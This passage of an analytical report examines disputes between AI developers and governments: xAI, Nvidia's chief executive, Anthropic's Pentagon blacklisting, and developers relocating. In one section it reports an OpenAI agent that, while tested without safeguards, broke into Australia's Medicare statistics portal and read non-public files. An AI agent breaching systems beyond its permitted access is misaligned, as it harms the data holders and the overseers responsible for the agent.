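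If the plaintiffs are right, xAI started this dispute by building faster than the rules allowed. Government lawyers have spent some time on it, and the government may find it harder to enforce the same law against other companies. But the government seems to have supported xAI by choice, and it had already made the rapid construction of data centres a national aim.

The case is more worrying as evidence that officials are lenient toward developers. Fisman and Wang found that politically connected Chinese companies had higher death rates among workers and, in years without a fatal accident, fewer reports of major safety violations. A developer that can count on federal lawyers to oppose an environmental lawsuit has less reason to wait for a permit. But the court may still rule against xAI, and one intervention does not show that officials would be as lenient about a dangerous model.

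### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal version of an agent, without the usual safeguards, by asking it to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files.

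OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, and then only by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents the government gave to parliament.

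Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce to examine whether the agent's actions broke Australian law and whether that law suits AI. The taskforce will also consider whether to refer the matter to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said the delay occurred because it needed time to validate and investigate the facts.

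The US government does not appear to have taken a side in public, though it had reasons to support OpenAI. The company was doing classified work for the Pentagon, and American officials had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) mentions. This apparent public silence suggests that American officials do not defend favoured developers every time a foreign government complains.

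American officials may have stayed out because little was at stake. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", since the portal held aggregated statistics and the agent saw no individual's medical records. OpenAI also admitted that its models had acted in ways it did not intend, which left American officials little to defend. X, by contrast, denied wrongdoing and faced a large fine. If Australian police charged OpenAI, or if the AI safety law that Canberra is considering for 2027 restricted the company, American officials would find it harder to decide whether to intervene.

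Governments probably turn down more requests for help from developers than the public record shows, because a request rarely makes the news unless the government acts on it. Counting the known disputes would therefore overstate how often governments join in.

### Nvidia's chief executive

The dispute at Nvidia, one of the reported future national champions, began inside the company. On 11 November 2026 the board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports of several affairs. One was with Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating for smuggling chips. China denies that she was a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

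On 17 November Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. They reversed their position on 22 November, according to a company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

In between, Trump argued at a press conference for Huang's return and sent senior officials to persuade the board, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). An unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns* said Vance acted as the president's emissary. The news site Semafor reported that Trump dialled into the board's meeting. Trump would not confirm this, but he told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

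Nvidia described the government's role more modestly, saying that senior officials had provided "input" that left the board confident Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Huang denies that the president pressured the directors. The directors also had a commercial reason to change their minds, since the share price had fallen after he left and opened 33% higher on the day the company announced his return.

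The intervention had political consequences. The Business Times quotes the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, warning about China's access to advanced chips and promising strong export controls. Such controls could undo some of the administration's decisions to allow sales. Congress was already investigating Huang, but WSVN's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* reports that the inquiry now extends to the president's intervention. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee from January, plans to question Rubio and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

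Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and his testimony gave the committees more to investigate. Lawmakers said he had told them that the White House had advised him to be "thoughtful" in his answers and had asked Nvidia for a donation to the president's new ballroom, reportedly $25 million.

Huang's conduct started the dispute and joining it hurt the administration, so this case comes closer to entrapment than the other three. But Trump reopened the matter after the board had settled it. Huang may have asked him to. They spoke on 22 November, and WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang had been regularly deleting his messages, including those with the president. Even a written request from Huang would not show that Trump would rather have refused.

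RAND's term "entanglement" fits better, because it covers cases where a protector treats an ally's interests as its own. In *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Orton (2026) reports that Trump wrote that reinstating Huang would be the best thing for Nvidia "and also, for the U.S.A." He may also have had personal motives. He is close to Huang and holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

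This case is hard to classify because alliance theory usually treats the protector as a single actor. Trump chose the dispute and got the credit, while some of the harm fell on Republicans in Congress who had not wanted Huang back and who were probably the ones drawn in against their will, if anyone was.

The episode is also relevant to moral hazard. Managers have little to gain from a state rescue if they expect to lose their jobs in it. At Nvidia, the government helped a chief executive get his job back after the board had refused to reinstate him. A personal scandal is very different from an AI accident, but managers elsewhere may now think that good relations with the White House protect both them and their companies.

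### Whether companies steer governments

The best evidence that companies steer governments comes from Nvidia's earlier dealings with Washington. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and cultivated allies in the White House, including David Sacks. He argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to local rivals and that American chips should become the world's standard. In July he made the case to Trump in the Oval Office, and the administration reversed its policy within days, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*.

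Trump has also said that he considered breaking up Nvidia before he "learned the facts". A company that can turn a president who considered breaking it up into its advocate does not need to entrap him in its disputes, because he will join them willingly.

The standard has a weakness, because entrapment requires a reluctant government and successful lobbying removes that reluctance. A government under a company's influence would therefore be classed as acting freely, even though the consequences for the public might be the same as if it had been entrapped. So finding no entrapment in these four disputes does not show that developers have little power over American policy.

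Defenders of the government's independence can reply that it got something in return. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) notes that officials tied the H20 decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, although insiders credited Huang. The administration later took 15% of the revenue from the H20 sales. It may have used Nvidia's chips as leverage and let Huang believe he had won the argument.

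Their stronger point is that the government chooses which disputes to join. It went to court for X but apparently left OpenAI to face Australia alone. It helped restore Huang despite his relationship with a suspected spy. Yet Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, days before the government took a stake in the company. The government also penalised Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was using. If developers could bring in the government whenever they wanted, the results would not be so uneven.

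Personal ties might explain the unevenness. Musk attended a White House state dinner the same day the Justice Department announced its support for X, and Huang is a friend of the president. But Musk had fallen out with Trump a year earlier, so a company that relies on such ties can lose its protection quickly.

Developers and their governments often want the same thing. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that American companies and officials both present regulation as a way of losing the AI race to China. This argument gives companies more freedom and politicians a simple story to tell voters. Abiri thinks it fails even by its own standards, partly because a lead in AI is too short-lived to justify giving up safeguards. But officials who sincerely believe it will see a foreign fine on an American developer as an attack on national security, even without prompting from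 the company.

On balance, the evidence suggests that officials choose which disputes to join, while companies have more influence over the policies that make those disputes seem worth joining. The main evidence for the companies' influence is Nvidia's success over the H20, and the account of that success relies partly on unnamed insiders.

### How export promotion could add to the exposure

Under the new export programme, American officials can introduce foreign buyers to packages of American AI. This could draw Washington into more disputes, but the fine on X and the Medicare breach are not evidence that it will. Both came before Commerce chose its first consortia, and neither involved a product that an embassy had helped to sell through the programme.

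Services Australia runs the Medicare portal. Suppose the American embassy in Canberra had introduced the agency to a package that included an OpenAI agent, and the agent had then broken into the portal. Albanese would have had reason to call the ambassador as well as Altman. The ambassador could hardly have treated the breach as a private company's problem after recommending the product. Other governments considering the same package would have watched how the American government responded.

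The number of sales matters too. Suppose each of the 33 consortia sold packages in three countries, and each sale had a 2% chance a year of leading to a ban or a serious accident. The programme would then produce about two such disputes a year. The figures are invented, but they show how a small risk on each sale could become a regular burden on diplomats.

Export finance would also put government money at risk. If a foreign regulator banned a package that a local company had bought with a federally guaranteed loan, the buyer might default and the US government would have to cover the loss. American officials would then have a reason to fight the ban even if they thought the regulator was right. This would be closer to entrapment than any of the four cases, because the officials would be protecting the government from a loss rather than pursuing a policy they already favoured.

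A buyer's government could also use the sale as leverage. It might threaten to cancel a large deal with American companies unless Washington made concessions on tariffs, and the companies that stood to lose the business would press Washington to agree.

An embassy that wants to keep selling its country's AI has reason to restrain the developers it promotes. OpenAI waited about a month after recording the Medicare breach before it told Australia. Diplomats trying to sell American AI there would have wanted the company to report the breach much sooner, and could have threatened to stop recommending its products. They would probably be more willing to do so if they could easily offer the customer another American developer.

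## Cases of developers refusing, withholding or relocating

A developer can pull back from its government in three ways. It can refuse a particular use, so that an agency keeps the model but may not aim weapons with it. It can cut off service altogether. Or it can move abroad, whether by transferring its headquarters or only by building its next data centre in another country. Scholars of alliances would call each of these abandonment. A government's diplomats can stop recommending a developer's products, and the government can also abandon the developer by dropping it as a supplier.

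In the best-documented case, Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses of its models, but did not cut off service and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The government then tried to stop every federal agency and defence contractor from dealing with the company.

### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

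Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. Military users could analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model already installed on a Pentagon system. It could only decline to supply a newer one, so even a complete break would have hurt the Pentagon gradually, as the installed model became outdated.

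In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

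On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI. After that, exempting Anthropic would have gone against department policy.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses.

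If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March,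 under two laws.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, giving the Pentagon another supplier. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safety measures as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which a news site later published.

But the government still wanted Anthropic's help. On 4 March, two days after writing a memo that described the company as hostile, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close". On 17 April, Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials. According to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

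Judge Lin had suspended the ban on 26 March, which may explain some of this renewed contact, but she did not require any agency to buy from Anthropic. The company seems to have regained some bargaining power by building a model that agencies wanted and that rivals may not have been able to match.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. The courts applied different laws and reached opposite results.

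| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won |
| Practical effect | Blocks this designation and the two orders of 27 February | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its own work |

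Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, which he finished one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. Lin found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure.

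The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do this, he raised only the risk that the company might tamper with a future version of Claude. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and their remaining objection was that they did not trust Anthropic.

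That objection was enough for the D.C. Circuit to let the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic admits it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse one the military needed.

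*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence for that fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms.

Judge Lin discussed what appear to be the same two incidents and gave them little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The complaint about an operation came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Lin's account of the facts is more persuasive, but the D.C. Circuit only had to decide whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and it deferred to officials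 on national security.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government only had to win once. The Pentagon can now remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still use it. This is much narrower than Hegseth's original order. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department had already conceded in the California case that the directives would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

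On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the requests the court denied.

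Meanwhile, the administration reportedly planned to name Anthropic a national champion, according to Stan. One part of the government could therefore promote Claude to foreign ministries while another kept it out of the Pentagon.

### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The Pentagon mainly argues that Amodei lacks the authority to forbid lawful military uses of his company's software, because nobody elected him, while commanders answer to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the law. It says that if every supplier could forbid lawful uses it disliked, the armed forces would have to consult a different set of private rules for each piece of software.

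The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have made little practical difference to the military. But officials objected to having to ask the company for exceptions. A commander facing an incoming attack would not want to depend on someone at Anthropic answering the phone, and by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

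A supplier might also add more limits once the military relied on it. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

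Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts a model can decline to buy it. Anthropic was refusing to sell its AI for use in autonomous weapons because it thought the AI could not do that job safely. It was not trying to stop the Pentagon from building such weapons with another company's AI.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance is different because it was also a judgement about what the law ought to forbid. A promise to stay within the law gives little protection if the law does not cover what AI has made possible. But a company that fills gaps in the law through its contracts is making a decision that Congress would normally make.

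Both principles can hold, since a supplier can set its terms and a buyer can refuse them. They seriously conflict only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth said he had many others, and OpenAI signed within hours. That weakens the Pentagon's claim that it was at Anthropic's mercy, and makes it hard to see why the government needed to do more than end the contract. The Pentagon's argument would be much stronger if only one company made a model good enough for an urgent military task.

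### Powers to compel supply

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That law lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. Officials could probably use it to get more of something a company already sells, but it is much less clear that they could make a developer change its terms or train a new model. The regulations for priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms.

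Compulsion would also have been a poor response to the Pentagon's own worry. If officials feared that Anthropic's engineers might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude, forcing them to build it against their company's wishes would have given them more reason to tamper. The engineers could also have resigned. Even if they stayed, it is harder for a government to check whether a research team has done its best work than to measure the steel it orders from a factory.

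The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control in steps. Officials would first ask for information and tests, then demand a say over who may use a model, and later reserve computing capacity for the state. They would take over a company only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. An executive order in June 2026 followed this pattern. It set up a voluntary process through which the government can see new models 30 days before release, but did not require developers to get a licence for them.

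Officials can also put pressure on a developer through the companies it depends on. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 that led to temporary restrictions on the model. A developer that rents its computers from Amazon would find it hard to resist if both Amazon and the government wanted a model withdrawn.

China has more of these indirect powers. Its officials can use data rules, model registration, state purchasing and access to computing power to influence a developer without seizing it. According to the Cairo Review, an outright takeover there could backfire because the company might lose its best researchers and fall behind.

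### What other developers can learn from the dispute

A developer that refuses the Pentagon can lose more than the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the maximum value of its contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the dispute. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was unrelated to weapons.

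The courts prevented much of that loss, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Judge Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but did not give her final ruling until more than five months later, and the D.C. Circuit never suspended the designation it was reviewing. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have survived the wait.

The two rulings also give developers conflicting guidance on how to refuse. According to Judge Lin, the government punished Anthropic mainly for speaking out, so a company might conclude that refusing quietly is safer. But quiet refusal offers little protection under the D.C. Circuit's reading, which makes the supplier's motive irrelevant and lets the Pentagon act on a reasonable fear that the product will not do what the military wants.

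The majority was also troubled by the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. A developer could avoid that objection by putting all its limits in the contract and none in the model, but it would then have to trust the customer to keep them.

Anthropic says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Several trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. If the fear spreads, developers will drop limits on military use before anyone asks them to.

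In the worked illustration, contracts made a developer more careful because an accident would end them. But Anthropic lost its contract without an accident, because it kept two limits it considered necessary for safety. A company that saw this would have reason to please the customer, and whether that made it more careful would depend on what the customer wanted.

Refusing also brought Anthropic some allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. OpenAI and Google were competing for the same military work. A developer that drops its limits to keep a customer may upset the researchers it needs to build its next model.

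### Threats to leave and actual moves

Developers have talked about leaving a country more often than they have left one. The table sets out four cases.

| Case | What happened | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. | Nothing |
| Manus, 2025–2026 | The start-up moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a sale to Meta. Beijing reviewed the sale and reportedly ordered the companies to undo it. | Headquarters and some staff |
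| OpenAI in Britain, 2026 | OpenAI reportedly paused a data-centre project, citing energy costs and regulation. | Nothing, but Britain lost expected investment, at least for a time |
| Anthropic and Britain, 2026 | After the Pentagon dispute, British officials reportedly tried to persuade Anthropic to expand in London. | Not the headquarters, which stayed in San Francisco |

Altman made his remark while European legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, so it was probably lobbying. The EU was too large a market to give up lightly, and OpenAI still sells there.

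Manus is the only one of the four that changed its home country. It sells an AI agent that relies largely on other companies' models, so it did not have to move the huge data centres that a frontier developer uses for training. Moving did not free it from Beijing's oversight, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry began to examine whether the sale to Meta complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. Relocating does not change where a company's engineers developed its product, and founders with family or property in China have other reasons to heed its government.

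By pausing its project in Britain, OpenAI could put pressure on the government while risking much less. A company loses little by not starting a project, and it can offer to resume if electricity gets cheaper or the rules change. OpenAI may not have meant the pause as a tactic, since British industrial electricity is expensive and investors were pressing the company to control its spending. Its memorandum with the British government was non-binding and gave ministers no claim against it.

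British officials saw Anthropic's quarrel with the US government as an opportunity. A larger London office would give the company somewhere to expand if that relationship got worse, but the company would still be subject to American law.

### How mobile a frontier developer is

A trained model is a set of files that a company could copy to another continent within a day or so, but doing so may count as an export. The Commerce Department used its export controls against an Anthropic model in June 2026, and it might use them again to stop a developer that leaves the country from taking its best models.

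The computers are much harder to move. Many of OpenAI's planned data centres are in the United States. To replace them, OpenAI would need a country with a vast supply of spare electricity and permission to import the chips. The Gulf states have money and energy, but they need American approval to import advanced chips. A developer that left would also lose the chip-licence exemption for companies with American headquarters at the time it needed to build abroad.

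Changing the headquarters only on paper would have limited effect. American tax law generally still treats a company as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent. A sale to a foreign buyer would face a national-security review, after which the president could block it. Investors would probably also object, because OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and a fight with the US government would make those shares harder to price.

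Staff are the easiest part of a developer to relocate. The American government cannot stop a researcher from resigning and taking a job in London or Paris, and a few dozen people may account for much of a developer's advantage. However, they would have to leave the model and the computers behind, so a country that attracted them would gain a promising start-up rather than a company that could already compete with Anthropic.

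An American frontier developer therefore can't credibly threaten to leave altogether, but it can threaten to put its next data centre or research office elsewhere. That gives it some influence over local officials and electricity companies but little over the Pentagon. Refusing particular uses gives it more influence, because it can do that without moving anything.

### Smaller developers and other governments

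A smaller developer that rents its computers can move more easily, as Manus did. It may also want to, because the United States has more capital and more big customers. So a government in Europe or Asia has more reason than the US government to fear that its most promising developer will leave, and may offer generous support with weak conditions to keep it.

India's support for Sarvam could discourage the company from relocating, because it would presumably lose its subsidised computing power. France's shares in Mistral give the company less reason to stay, because they would keep their value if it moved. Either government could attach conditions to its support, such as repayment if the company leaves within five years. A strict condition might drive away a developer with better offers, though, and a weak one would not stop it from leaving.

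These governments could instead rely on American developers, but they could not compel those companies to supply them. They would also depend on the American government, whose June restrictions on Anthropic's model cut off foreign customers the company wanted to keep serving. A foreign ministry worried about losing access has as much reason to watch the American government as to watch the developer.
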